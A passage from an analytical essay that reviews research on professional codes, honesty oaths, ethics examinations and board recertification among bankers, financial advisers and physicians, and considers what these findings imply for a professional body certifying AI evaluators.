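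In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) ran the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East, with a top prize of about $140. They found no significant effect from thinking about work. In the Asia Pacific sample, bankers who had answered questions about their jobs reported only about 0.1 more wins in ten tosses than the control group. Both groups there cheated to some extent, reporting significantly more wins than honest reporting should produce.

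The new result does not prove that the original was a fluke. Of the 27 financial institutions the researchers approached, only two commercial banks agreed to take part, and none of the 14 investment banks did. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) acknowledges that banks confident in their culture may have been more willing. In the Middle Eastern sample, it is unclear whether the questions had made people think about banking at all. A word puzzle meant to check this found no sign that they had, perhaps because the expected answers suited investment bankers better. The same puzzle did find signs of it in the much larger Asia Pacific sample.

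Professional identity can probably make conduct better or worse, depending on the norms that people in a workplace share. The evidence that it can worsen conduct comes from one bank, and these experiments provide no solid example of it improving conduct. A professional body for AI evaluators would strengthen their professional identity before anyone knows which norms come with it. A stronger identity should make evaluators more honest if they take pride in finding problems that the developer missed, but it could make them more lenient if they take pride in helping models launch on time.

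The body could test this by asking a random half of its members about their work before a coin-tossing task, but there may be too few frontier evaluators for a reliable result.

### Twenty-one ways to promise honesty

Cohn and colleagues suggested that bankers might behave better if they took a professional oath, and the Netherlands introduced one in 2015. The largest experiment on oaths suggests that their effect depends heavily on the wording.

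Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University and colleagues tested 21 oaths on more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States, in a study published in Nature Human Behaviour and described in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025). Participants earned money from online tasks and then declared their earnings, which were taxed at 35%. They could under-report without penalty, and about a quarter did. Some participants took an oath before the tasks, others took one just before declaring their income, and a comparison group took none.

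Ten of the oaths reduced cheating and 11 had no effect. Under the best oath, participants withheld 11.6% of the tax due, compared with 21% in the group without an oath. That oath was a promise to be honest specifically about the final income from the task. Its measured effect is probably a little exaggerated, because the best of 21 results is likely to owe something to luck. But if the groups were similar in size, each had roughly 1,000 people, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

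Other successful oaths presented honesty as all or nothing, or named a specific consequence of cheating, such as less money for the Red Cross. The unsuccessful ones tended to be about character or society in general, such as "I am an honest person" and "Honesty fosters trust in society". The researchers think specific statements work because they make it harder for people to justify a lie to themselves. Oaths worked slightly better when people took them immediately before reporting their income. The most effective oath worked better when people typed it out than when they ticked a box.

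This experimental evidence favors a rule requiring evaluators to report every test over a promise to "act with integrity". An evaluator who had just typed "this report includes every test I ran on this model" would find it harder to justify leaving one out.

An oath may have less effect when colleagues would also benefit from a lie. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) tested this in seven studies with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico. Participants could earn more by lying about a die roll or a similar private task. Some worked alone, and others had a partner who would usually share the gains. For people working alone, a simple promise to tell the truth reduced the odds of a more profitable answer by about 21%. For people who took the oath and had a partner, the odds were only 5% lower than for people working alone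 without an oath, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the last of the seven studies, participants were paid only when two die rolls matched, which should happen in about 17% of rounds. People working alone reported matches in 32% of rounds without the oath and 27% with it, while pairs reported them in 37% without it and 36% with it. Having a partner did not clearly increase dishonesty across all seven studies, so the stronger finding is that the oath was less effective when people worked in pairs.

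A smaller experiment with future managers, *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, also suggests that oaths work better against some lies than others. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% without an oath to 41% with one, although the evidence for this overall reduction was fairly weak. The oath was much more effective against lies that harmed the recipient than against lies that benefited both sides. A flattering report from Joan may be closer to the second kind, since both her firm and its client may benefit, while the people at risk from the model have no part in the exchange.

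All these results warrant some caution. Zickfeld and colleagues note that studies outside the laboratory have found mixed or no support for oaths, and that journals appear to favour positive results. They also cite failed replications and evidence of fraudulent data in related research.

### Having a code and enforcing it

Once an organisation has published a code, enforcing it means investigating complaints and penalising people who break it, including those the organisation would rather keep. None of the experiments so far involved enforcement, because participants faced no penalty for breaking a code or an oath.

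The main evidence on enforcement comes from workplaces. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined the results of more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. According to *Effective, but not all the time* (Kotzian, Stöber and colleagues, 2021), this analysis linked having a code to intentions and behaviour that were less ethical, and enforcing a code to more ethical conduct.

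An association between codes and misconduct does not show that codes make people behave worse. A company may adopt a code because it has just had a scandal, or the code may lead employees to recognise as misconduct things they had previously done without thinking. Similarly, enforcement may not explain the better conduct associated with it, since a company that punishes its best salesman for lying to customers probably already has honest managers. Kotzian and colleagues also point out that most of the relevant studies in a later review found a positive relationship between codes and conduct.

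The existence of a code therefore predicts behaviour poorly, and enforcement probably predicts it better. CIPD, the British professional body for human resources staff, likewise advises that codes do little unless employers actively enforce them. If the British consortium publishes its code without a complaints procedure, it will be relying on publication alone, which has weaker evidence behind it than enforcement.

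The meta-analysis also found, unexpectedly, that several factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted unethical intentions. This matters for the ACM experiment, which measured only intentions. A questionnaire might understate some influences on behaviour, though it could also exaggerate a code's effect if people promise more than they do.

An organisation can also strengthen a code by showing that its leaders take it seriously. Kotzian and colleagues gave participants codes with the same rules, but varied whether the tone was positive or negative and whether the company's executive board had signed. The signature made the code more effective at changing what participants said they would do, while the tone made no difference. A professional body might find this effect difficult to reproduce, because its president can sign the code but has no say over an evaluator's salary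 or promotion. A developer's chief executive could help by publicly promising to accept unfavourable reports from evaluators who follow the code.

Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, proposed that a code's effect depends on several factors besides its existence, including its content.

### How far the results apply to an evaluator

The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Sample | Task | Comparison | Result |
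|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | 63 students and 105 professional developers | 11 hypothetical dilemmas | ACM code or a general statement about ethics | No significant difference on any dilemma |
| Cohn and colleagues | 128 employees of one bank | Reporting ten private coin tosses for money | Questions about work or unrelated subjects | 58.2% reported wins after questions about work, 51.6% otherwise |
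| Rahwan and colleagues | 768 bankers in two regions | Reporting ten private coin tosses for money | Questions about work or unrelated subjects | No significant difference; about one point in the Asia Pacific sample |
| 21-oath experiment, reported by Young | More than 21,000 people in Britain and the US | Declaring taxable earnings | One of 21 oaths or none | 11.6% of tax withheld under the best oath, 21% without one; 11 oaths had no effect |
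| Zickfeld and colleagues | 7,566 people in three countries | Reporting die rolls or similar private outcomes for money | Oath or none, alone or with a partner | Odds of a more profitable answer 21% lower with an oath alone, 5% lower with an oath and a partner (not significant) |
| *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* | More than 30 years of research | Unethical decisions at work | Having a code and enforcing one | Having a code associated with worse conduct, enforcement with better |

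The ACM experiment comes closest to Joan's occupation but least resembles the pressure she faces. Its participants had no manager or client, so they risked nothing by answering honestly. If a code has little effect when honesty carries no risk, the text alone seems unlikely to persuade someone to risk a contract. But the experiment was too small to establish that a code has little effect.

The coin-tossing experiments used real money, and the bankers knew that nobody could catch them misreporting their tosses. An evaluator is in a similar position when only she has seen the raw records of a test. The experiments can't show how evaluators would behave, because the results depended on the culture of particular banks. But they give a professional body a reason to find out what its members admire in one another before encouraging them to identify more closely with the profession.

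The experiment with 21 oaths most closely resembles signing an evaluation report, because participants knew the true figure, could gain by reporting a different one and had to make a statement first. Nobody faced a penalty, so the most effective oath can't have worked through fear of expulsion, and a professional body could use such an oath even while its disciplinary powers were weak. But an evaluator is less likely to be tempted to invent a figure than to decide that a run with an awkward result was badly set up and leave it out, and she may be right about the run. A good declaration would therefore require her to list every run and give a reason for each one she excluded.

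The studies with partners are more relevant to commercial pressure, because Joan's colleagues may depend on the same contract and loyalty to them can also feel like a moral duty. The oath had the least effect in these studies. The sums were also tiny, typically a pound or two, whereas a large contract could decide whether her colleagues keep their jobs. An oath alone is unlikely to be enough. Her firm could reduce the pressure by not tying her pay to whether the client returns.

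The workplace research covers real pressure from managers and colleagues, so its finding on enforcement probably applies to Joan more directly than a laboratory result does. This research is also the hardest to interpret, because the companies themselves chose whether to enforce their codes.

A professional body could improve on this evidence by testing declarations on its own members. It could randomly assign different wordings to reports, obtain the raw records for a sample of those reports and count the tests evaluators had left out. Developers would have to agree to share the records, and the body would need many reports if omissions were rare. The declaration should cover the version the client receives, because otherwise a manager could delete the unfavourable test after Joan had signed.

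## Financial advisers and bankers: examinations, designations and an oath

Researchers can follow the conduct of named people in American finance for years, whereas experiments on codes and oaths last a few minutes. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the country's brokers, publishes their records in a free database called BrokerCheck. The records include customer complaints, regulatory actions, dismissals and criminal proceedings. About one adviser in 15 had a history of serious misconduct in January 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor's *'Naming and Shaming' Discourages Advisor Misconduct* (2025).

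The records are imperfect, because a complaint doesn't prove that an adviser did anything wrong, and clients who never notice bad advice don't complain. But registration is compulsory, so BrokerCheck covers people with and without a professional title in the same way.

Financial advisers also face a conflict of interest similar to an outside evaluator's. The client expects advice in her own interest, while the adviser's employer wants to sell her something. A dishonest adviser usually harms the client, but an evaluator's clients have less reason to complain about dishonesty, because it may please them and harm other people instead.

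### An examination that changed in 2010

Americans who sell securities and also want to sell investment advice commonly take the Series 66 examination. Before 2010, 80% of its questions covered rules and ethics, such as when an adviser may hold a client's money and the duty to put the client's interests first. The other 20% covered technical material, such as capital market theory. After calls for more technical training, a new version that divided its questions equally between the two areas took effect on 1 January 2010.

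In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used this change to study advisers' later conduct. Their data covered nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers between 2007 and 2017 (Sutherland, *Study finds ethics can be taught*, 2020). They compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same location and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version, which covered more ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in any given year.

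This design largely avoids a selection effect because the version people took depended on when they qualified. Careful and careless advisers alike sat the older version if they qualified in 2008 and the newer one if they qualified in 2011. A few may have hurried to qualify before the change or waited until after it, but the researchers concluded that selection into the qualification did not explain the result.

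This comparison is still weaker evidence than a lottery would give. People who qualified before 2010 started their careers in a different job market, which may have affected their conduct in ways the comparison did not account for. The pass mark may also have changed. On the same day, the pass mark for a sister examination, the Series 65, rose from 68.5% to 72%, according to RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010). If the same happened to the Series 66, the newer version was harder to pass. But a harder examination should keep more people out, so it is unlikely to explain worse conduct among those who passed.

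Advisers who took the older version might have behaved better only because they knew more rules. To check this, the researchers looked separately at theft, fraud and deceit, which everyone knows are wrong. There were 18,754 such incidents, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, and the advisers who had studied more ethics were again less likely to have committed them. The researchers infer that the examination affected what advisers considered acceptable.

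Like PECB's multiple-choice paper, the Series 66 can't test whether candidates will stay honest under pressure, but preparing for it may have improved their conduct. A large section on conflicts of interest and honest reporting could therefore be worthwhile in an AI examination.

The change made the most difference to the least experienced advisers and had little or no effect on those who had already committed misconduct in their previous role. Walsh, in an article also called *Can ethics be taught?*, adds that it often did not affect advisers at firms where misconduct was common either. An examination would probably do more for a graduate joining a careful evaluation firm than for an experienced evaluator at a lenient one.

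Advisers who had studied more ethics were also the most likely to leave Wells Fargo after news broke in 2016 that it had opened millions of fake accounts. Across the industry, they were 6.5% more likely to leave firms before a major scandal, so their departures gave some warning of it. A professional body for AI could watch for similar resignations from AI developers, but it would have so few members that it would struggle to tell a warning from ordinary turnover.

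The study compared two versions of a required examination, so it can't show what a voluntary one would do. Requiring the examination brings in newcomers who would not otherwise have taken it, who seem to benefit most from the ethics material, as well as people with a record of misconduct, who seem to benefit least. The researchers did not assess whether the extra technical questions led to better investment advice, so they can't say whether the 2010 change was a mistake overall.

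### Planners with a voluntary title

American advisers can also earn voluntary titles. The best known is Certified Financial Planner (CFP), whose holders pass a six-hour examination and agree to put clients' interests before their own. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about CFP holders' conduct.

Camarda (2017), in *Relation between financial advisory designations and FINRA misconduct*, studied 26,667 people licensed to sell securities to the public in Florida, 9.5% of whom were CFPs. Those who were CFPs or held one of two other designations had materially fewer adverse entries on their records. Camarda, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Badges of Misconduct*, examined all 625,980 people on FINRA's register and instead found elevated misconduct among CFPs.

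The difference probably has a lot to do with people's jobs. FINRA also registers people such as traders and research analysts, who have far fewer opportunities to mislead families about their pensions. Suppose that 10% of ordinary advisers and 1% of other registered staff have a record of misconduct, and that half of the people without the CFP title are advisers. The overall rate for people without the title is then 5.5%. If all CFPs are advisers and 8% of them have a record, their rate is higher than that of everyone else combined but lower than that of other advisers.

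Tharp, Camarda and colleagues (2021), in *Do CFP® professionals engage in less misconduct?*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Across their whole sample, the odds of misconduct were 1.86 times as high for CFPs as for others. When they included only people identified as financial advisers and adjusted for other differences, the odds were 0.84 times as high for CFPs as for others. Tharp and Camarda disclose that Tharp is a CFP and that Camarda sued the body that awards the title and gave up the title after a dispute.

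Selection could easily account for the remaining 16% difference in odds if careful advisers were even slightly more likely to seek the title. The CFP Board can also reject applicants with bad records and revoke the title after misconduct, after which the adviser counts as a non-member. Camarda's 2017 paper acknowledges that screening and revocation could lower members' rates, but reports no clear sign that they distorted its results. That seems too confident, because the paper compares people at one point in time and can't separate those who never had the title from those who lost it.

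The CFP title may still help an investor choose an adviser, but the evidence that the training changed anyone's conduct is much weaker than the evidence from the Series 66 study. Researchers could learn more by comparing candidates who narrowly passed the CFP examination with those who narrowly failed.

Investors also need to know when a member has a bad record. In 2019, The Wall Street Journal compared more than 72,000 profiles on the CFP Board's planner-search website with BrokerCheck. The website had left out misconduct or customer complaints for thousands of planners, according to InvestmentNews' *CFP Board omits thousands of regulatory, criminal problems of its certificants* (2019). A professional body benefits when its members look good, so it has a conflict of interest if it is the only keeper of their records. The newspaper could make this check because an independent public record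 existed, which is not the case for AI evaluators.

Publicity may also affect conduct directly. In 2016, researchers ranked financial firms by the share of their advisers with misconduct records and published the names of the worst 20, but not the next 20. ThinkAdvisor reports that by 2024 misconduct rates had fallen only at the named firms. Part of that fall could be a return towards the average, since the worst firms had the most room to improve. The result still suggests that a regulator could put pressure on evaluation firms by publishing their records, whether or not they belonged to a professional body.

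### The Dutch banker's oath

Since 2013, the Netherlands has required senior executives and supervisory board members at financial institutions to take an oath, according to Dutch News' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). In 2015 the law extended this requirement to ordinary bank employees, who swear or promise, among other things, to make the customer's interests central, follow the rules that apply to them and act openly. They sign the oath at a ceremony their employer arranges.

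An independent foundation can discipline bankers who break the oath. It issued 59 rulings between 2016 and 2019, in a sector with about 87,000 bank employees. Even in the busiest year, it issued only one ruling for every 3,600 employees. A survey of 800 bankers suggested that they had little faith in the oath.

In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) tested whether reminding bankers of the oath changed their advice. They sent 51 professional mystery shoppers to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks between August 2019 and March 2020. The bankers did not know they were in a study.

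Each shopper asked about a loan to buy an €8,000 car and claimed to have €12,000 in savings. According to a Dutch budgeting institute's calculator, the customer should keep €3,800 for emergencies, which left €8,200, enough to buy the car outright. A loan would cost the customer interest and fees but earn money for the bank. Dutch law had banned commissions for advisers in 2013, but selling a loan could still help a banker meet performance targets.

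The researchers randomly divided the visits into three groups of 67. In the first, the shopper only asked for advice. In the second, the shopper first mentioned having heard that bank employees took an oath and asked what it was for. In the third, the shopper complained that their own bank cared more about profits than clients and asked how this bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath. Afterwards, the shopper rated how strongly the banker had recommended the loan and the savings, each on a scale from 0 to 6.

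The published percentages imply these numbers of visits:

| Shopper's opening question | Loan favoured | Neither favoured | Savings favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 (46.3%) | 3 (4.5%) | 33 (49.3%) |
| About clients' interests | 24 (35.8%) | 8 (11.9%) | 35 (52.2%) |
| About the oath | 20 (29.9%) | 12 (17.9%) | 35 (52.2%) |

Asking about the oath reduced the share of bankers who favoured the loan by 16.4 percentage points. If the question had no effect, a difference that large would arise only about 4% of the time. Most of the change came from bankers who gave neutral advice instead, and hardly any more recommended using the savings, which was the better option for the customer. The average strength of the advice did not change significantly. In an evaluation firm, a similar reminder might lead evaluators to call results inconclusive instead of reporting that a model is safe. That would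 be an improvement, but it would not give the reader a clear warning.

Weitzel and Kirchler suggest that the oath has a special role, because the question about clients' interests had no statistically significant effect. Their data support this only weakly, since the results for the two questions differed by just four visits, which could easily be chance.

All the bankers were subject to the oath, so the study can't show whether taking it improved anyone's conduct. Nearly half favoured the loan when nobody mentioned the oath. The question may also have worked for reasons unrelated to conscience. When the researchers asked 130 financial professionals for the most likely explanation, 30% said the customer seemed more likely to complain, and 20% said the customer seemed to know more about money. Most of the rest chose a sense of moral obligation or a simple reminder.

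Dutch officials and regulators had expected the oath to have a larger effect. Before the results were known, 122 of them made predictions that implied, on average, a fall from 63% to 37% in the share of bankers favouring the loan. An earlier trial in the Netherlands used a similar scenario to test a bank's ethics training programme and found no effect on advice, so other ethics courses may not reproduce the Series 66 result.

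The Dutch oath is also general, and a banker may have sworn it years before meeting a particular customer, unlike the promises that worked best in the experiment with 21 oaths. If evaluators had to make a specific declaration in each report, the reminder should come from the report form or a regulator, because a client hoping for a favourable result has little reason to give one.

Australia's Banking and Finance Oath is voluntary. Its wording was settled in 2011 for individuals who "might agree to adopt" it, according to Firstlinks' *The Banking and Finance Oath is a tough ask*. A headline in Professional Planner's *Banking and Finance Oath* reports that the group that ran the oath became part of The Ethics Centre in 2021.

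### A standards board that banks could leave

Britain's banks tried to improve their culture through a voluntary organisation, the Banking Standards Board, which opened in 2015 as a non-profit funded by its member firms. In 2021 it admitted other financial firms and became the Financial Services Culture Board. It assessed each member's culture, reported the results privately to that firm's board and published only aggregate figures. It also ran trials and gave guidance.

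The Board announced its closure in January 2023. It was solvent, but it was not confident that its income would last the year, and its projects ran over many months. In the *Statement on wind-up of FSCB* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FCA's head, Nikhil Rathi, said the Board had helped the industry take "huge strides" on culture. But firms chose whether to join, so even a steady improvement in members' results would not show that the Board had caused it.

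Banks could leave the Board when money was tight, but the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for banks in 2016, bound them by law for as long as they did banking in Britain. Nobody could take one of a bank's most senior jobs without a regulator's approval. Each senior manager had a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators could fine or ban those who failed in their duties.

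The regime's survival doesn't prove that it made bankers behave better. The Board may also have learned things about a bank's culture that managers would have hidden from a regulator. But a similar statement of responsibilities would have helped with the open connection in Irregular's tests, because each company would have had to name a manager responsible for checking it.

Statutory rules can also weaken a voluntary body. The Lending Standards Board, which oversaw how British lenders treated small businesses, closed in October 2025 after the largest high street banks withdrew. The Intermediary's *Lending Standards Board to close, removing independent lending protection for SMEs* reports that the banks argued the FCA's Consumer Duty, a set of rules on how firms treat customers, already covered these businesses. Credit Connect's *Lending Standards Board announces closure* reports that Emma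 Lovell, the body's chief executive, disagreed, saying its closure left "a clear gap where statutory regulation doesn't reach". Some smaller lenders had stayed, but Financial Institutions News' *LSB closes after 15 years of independent oversight in financial services* says that others found it harder to justify taking part once the big banks had gone.

This is a reason to doubt that Britain's voluntary code for AI assurance will lead smoothly to legislation. If Parliament later regulated only the largest developers, those developers could treat the new law as a reason to stop supporting the code, even where the code demanded more. A professional body that depended on their fees might then have to close, leaving evaluators of other AI systems without a code or anyone to enforce it. Parliament could reduce this risk by writing the code into the law, and the body could ask its largest funders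 to commit money for several years at a time.

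## Physicians: voluntary board certification and recertification

American doctors need a state licence to practise. Most also hold board certification, which a private board awards after specialist training and an examination. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS) oversees 24 of these boards, which together have certified more than a million people, according to ABMS (2026). The law doesn't require certification, but many hospitals and insurers do. Becker's *The real 'gatekeeper' in medicine* summarises criticisms of the system by the physician Paul Teirstein, who says about 95% of doctors are certified.

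In *The American Board of Internal Medicine maintenance of certification lawsuit*, Hudes (2026) imagines a cardiologist in private practice who stops renewing his certification. His insurer notices, and his hospital reconsiders whether he may treat patients there. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) responds to such complaints by saying that renewal is voluntary and that hospitals and insurers make these decisions. That is true, but for the cardiologist, certification has in effect become a contract condition.

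ABIM certifies internists, who specialise in the medical care of adults. Certificates it issued before 1990 last for life, but those issued from 1990 onwards expire after ten years unless the doctor recertifies. Many younger doctors resent the exemption for older certificates, but it gave researchers a way to test whether recertification works.

### Two groups of internists, two years apart

*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2014) compared internists who certified in 1989 with others who certified in 1991 and had to recertify in 2001. ABIM had decided in 1986 to require recertification, so a few doctors may have hurried to certify before the requirement began, but most could not have finished their training any sooner.

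The researchers followed patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Their main outcome was hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, such as those for an amputation after complications of diabetes.

| | Exempt (certified 1989) | Required to recertify (certified 1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Internists | 974 | 956 |
| Patients | 69,830 | 84,215 |
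| Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, 1999–2000 | 37.0 | 37.9 |
| The same, 2002–2005 | 61.4 | 61.8 |
| Annual cost per patient, 1999–2000 | $5,133 | $5,157 |
| The same, 2002–2005 | $7,793 | $7,633 |

Admissions rose in both groups as the patients aged. After adjustment, the requirement added 0.1 admissions per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. That interval rules out an effect of more than about 3% in either direction. Costs grew by $167 less per patient in the group that had to recertify, a saving of about 2.5%.

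Bradley Gray, who works for ABIM, thinks recertification made internists more knowledgeable, so they ordered fewer tests and referred fewer patients to specialists. In an interview, *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs*, he said that saving even 0.5% of Medicare's budget of over $500 billion would be worth $25 billion a year, but the correct figure is $2.5 billion. The saving could still easily justify the programme. Each internist who had to recertify had about 88 patients in the sample, so a saving of $167 per patient comes to roughly $14,700 a year. *Medical specialty certification in the United States* cites an estimate that a later, more demanding version of the programme costs a general internist $23,607 over ten years, or about $2,400 a year.

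The National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS), a rival board that Teirstein founded, has published several reviewers' comments on the study. One reviewer objected that ABIM employed several of the researchers, that the exempt doctors were older and had scored lower on their first examination, and that the researchers may have looked at many outcomes before finding one that favoured recertification. Another found no clear faults in the method. Comparing how each group changed removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups, but not of a difference that was already growing before 2001.

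The admissions result is also weaker evidence about quality than it first appears. Medical Economics' *Little difference found in outcomes* reports that Thomas Lee, who wrote an editorial on the study, pointed out that the measure was meant to show whether a population can get primary care, not how well individual doctors provide it. Gray makes much the same point.

A similar saving would be harder to interpret in AI evaluation. If a doctor orders fewer tests and her patients are hospitalized no more often, she is probably being efficient. But an evaluator who runs fewer tests may have missed something, and there may be no later record that shows it.

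### Internists in veterans' hospitals

The same issue of the medical journal JAMA carried a second comparison. *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) covered 71 internists with certificates that expired and 34 with permanent ones at four medical centres for military veterans. The researchers checked ten measures of routine care for 68,213 patients, including bowel cancer screening, blood pressure control and the use of aspirin after a heart attack. None of the ten differed significantly between the groups.

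This study is less able than Gray's to separate the effect of recertification from other differences between the doctors. It covers a single year, so it can't show whether either group changed. The researchers adjusted for years since certification, but they couldn't compare doctors with the same experience and different certificates, because every doctor with a permanent certificate had qualified before every doctor with an expiring one. Recertification could have improved the younger doctors' care while their lack of experience made it worse, leaving no visible difference.

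The sample was also so small that, for aspirin after a heart attack, the odds could have been anywhere from 42% lower to 68% higher in one group than in the other. Lee noted that both groups did better than the general population on all the measures, which he took as a reminder that teams now provide much of health care. If a nurse or a computer reminds every doctor to order a screening test, the doctor's own certificate may matter little. AI evaluators also work in teams, so a study of individual certificates could have the same problem.

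*Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies, of which 16 linked recertification to better outcomes, 14 found no association and three linked it to worse ones. The quality of the studies was too low for firm conclusions.

### Discipline and examination scores

The boards also cite research on misconduct to defend recertification. ABMS's *Research Shows Physicians Who Participate in Continuing Certification Are Less Likely to Face Disciplinary Actions* (2023) highlights a study of 47,971 general internists, all of whom were required to recertify. Those who had not passed the recertification examination within ten years were about twice as likely to face disciplinary action from a state medical board as those who had.

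Doctors who failed the examination were disciplined at similar rates to those who never took it. The researchers argued that if passing were only a sign of conscientiousness, doctors who took the examination and failed should have been disciplined less often than those who never tried. This is a good reason to think that the examination measures something relevant to conduct. But it doesn't show that preparing for the examination improved anyone, because doctors who failed may have known too little for years.

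Data on anesthesiologists suggest that such comparisons can be quite misleading. Their board began issuing ten-year certificates in 2000. Among doctors with the new certificates, state boards disciplined 8.2% of those who didn't complete the recertification requirements on time and 1.9% of those who did. After adjustment, the risk of discipline was 4.6 times as high for those who missed the deadline.

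If recertifying had caused that whole difference, the rate of discipline should have fallen sharply once recertification became a requirement. About 90% of the doctors with new certificates completed it, compared with only about 10% of those who certified between 1994 and 1999, for whom it was voluntary. The earlier group's rate of discipline should then have been roughly three times the later group's, but it was only 15% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap between doctors who recertified and those who didn't was therefore probably a selection effect, although recertifying may have a modest benefit.

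Results on the anesthesiologists' board examination also did little to predict disciplinary action. Of the 48 doctors who met every requirement except passing the examination, one was disciplined, compared with six of the 67 who passed but missed another requirement. These numbers are small, but they suggest that failing to complete routine requirements may be at least as useful a warning as failing the examination.

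There is better evidence that scores predict patients' outcomes. A 2024 study compared newly qualified doctors in a way that reduced the influence of differences between hospitals and their patients, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Patients whose doctors had scored in the top quarter on the certification examination were 8% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctors had scored in the bottom quarter, and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital in that time, AAHPM's *In Other News* reports. Ratings by the doctors' supervisors during training did not predict these outcomes. Even the bottom quarter had passed, so a patient who knows only that a doctor is certified can't tell how well the doctor scored.

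ABIM (2025) reports a similar result for its new continuous assessment, based on more than 4,000 hospital doctors and 260,000 admissions. Death rates were again 8% lower for patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter. But these patients were treated in the two years before the doctors started the assessment, so taking it can't have caused the difference. The study is useful evidence that scores predict patient deaths, but it doesn't test whether the assessment improves care.

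High scores don't guarantee good care either. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a 2008 study in which patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 17% more likely to receive all three recommended checks for diabetes. But even doctors who scored over 600 provided all three only 40% of the time.

### The revolt against recertification

The boards' basic argument for recertification, which doesn't depend on any of these studies, is that people forget what they have learned and medical knowledge keeps growing. Furman McDonald, ABIM's president, made this argument in Healio's *'That criticism was justified'* (2024). A certificate from 1995 is therefore poor evidence of what a doctor knows about current drugs.

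*Maintenance of Certification* (Kempen, 2013) reports that in 2000 ABMS made all 24 boards limit their certificates to ten years, although several had initially opposed the idea. The price of recertifying in general internal medicine rose from $795 that year to $1,940 in 2014, when ABIM also greatly expanded its requirements. Nearly 23,000 physicians signed a petition against the changes. Many complained that they were memorising trivia and filling in forms to keep their jobs. *Anti-Maintenance of Certification and Elderly Physician Supply* (Shakya, Nepal and Timmons, 2024) notes that critics fear the burden could drive older doctors out of medicine.

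In February 2015, under pressure, ABIM suspended its requirements on practice assessment, patient safety and patients' views for at least two years, and promised an examination closer to what doctors do in practice (KevinMD, 2015). The suspended requirements were those most concerned with how doctors treated their patients. An AI scheme could come under similar pressure to keep a multiple-choice paper and drop its practical test, which would probably be the most expensive and inconvenient part.

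Since 2022, ABIM has offered a continuous alternative to the ten-year examination. Doctors answer up to 30 questions every three months, can look things up, and get immediate feedback. After five years, they learn whether they have passed. In 2026, 85% of doctors due for assessment chose this option, according to ABIM. In a survey, 95% of respondents said they had learned from the questions, and 73% said they had changed their care or intended to, though some may not have followed through. ABIM (2026) announced that it will extend the option to specialists in heart rhythm disorders in 2027.

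ABIM also stopped requiring doctors to earn points every two years. The change, in October 2024, affected the certification status of nearly 12,000 people, according to Medical Economics' *ABIM eliminates two-year points requirement for MOC*. The assessment requirement remains, and ABIM reports that 98–99% of certificates due for assessment meet it each year. If recertification improves care, it probably does so mainly by getting doctors to study, because it excludes so few of them.

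Teirstein objects that ABIM has a financial interest in keeping the programme. He says maintenance fees brought in $62 million of its $105 million revenue in 2023. His own board, NBPAS, renews certification based on continuing education, with no further examination. But the study of internists found that they were disciplined no less often in states that required more continuing education. That finding is also a reason to doubt PECB's renewal rule for AI auditors, which counts hours of professional development.

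In August 2026, Florida's medical board allowed NBPAS members to advertise themselves as specialists. In *American Board of Medical Specialties Statement on the Florida Board of Medicine's Decision* (2026), ABMS objects that NBPAS has never run its own initial examination.

Doctors have also gone to court, with limited success. A group of internists argued that ABIM illegally forced them to buy renewals, because employers were unlikely to hire them without one. An appeals court ruled for ABIM, according to PYMNTS's *Medical Board Wins Appeal of Antitrust Suit*. MLex's *American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology wins against US tying case* (2025) reports that the psychiatrists' board won a similar case in October 2025, by two votes to one. But in July 2026 a federal court let a monopolisation claim against ABIM proceed while dismissing the other claims, according to *ABIM Lawsuit* (2026) by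 ACOI, an association of osteopathic internists that is one of the plaintiffs. An AI body could face similar lawsuits if enough clients insisted on its certificate, so it would be wise to let rival certificates compete on published standards.

### Examining AI evaluators more than once

An AI scheme would have to establish whether passing its examination predicts how evaluators behave, and whether repeating it improves their behaviour. ABIM's results give some hope that scores would be predictive, but the link may be stronger in medicine, where ignorance can directly harm a patient. An evaluator's score might predict how often she underestimates a model, but it seems less likely to predict whether she will report a result that her client dislikes. The certifying body could also record whether members complete their paperwork on time, which would cost little and may be a better guide to their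 reliability than the examination.

Unlike ABIM, the body would have no agreed outcome to compare with its members' scores. It could start by comparing them with results on a practical test, but with few members it could detect only a large difference. If the scores proved informative, the body should publish them in broad bands, because reporting only a pass would hide the difference between its best and worst members.

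Repeating the examination is easier to justify in AI than in medicine because AI methods change faster. Short quarterly questions could teach evaluators about a newly discovered fault within months, but they could not replace a practical test.

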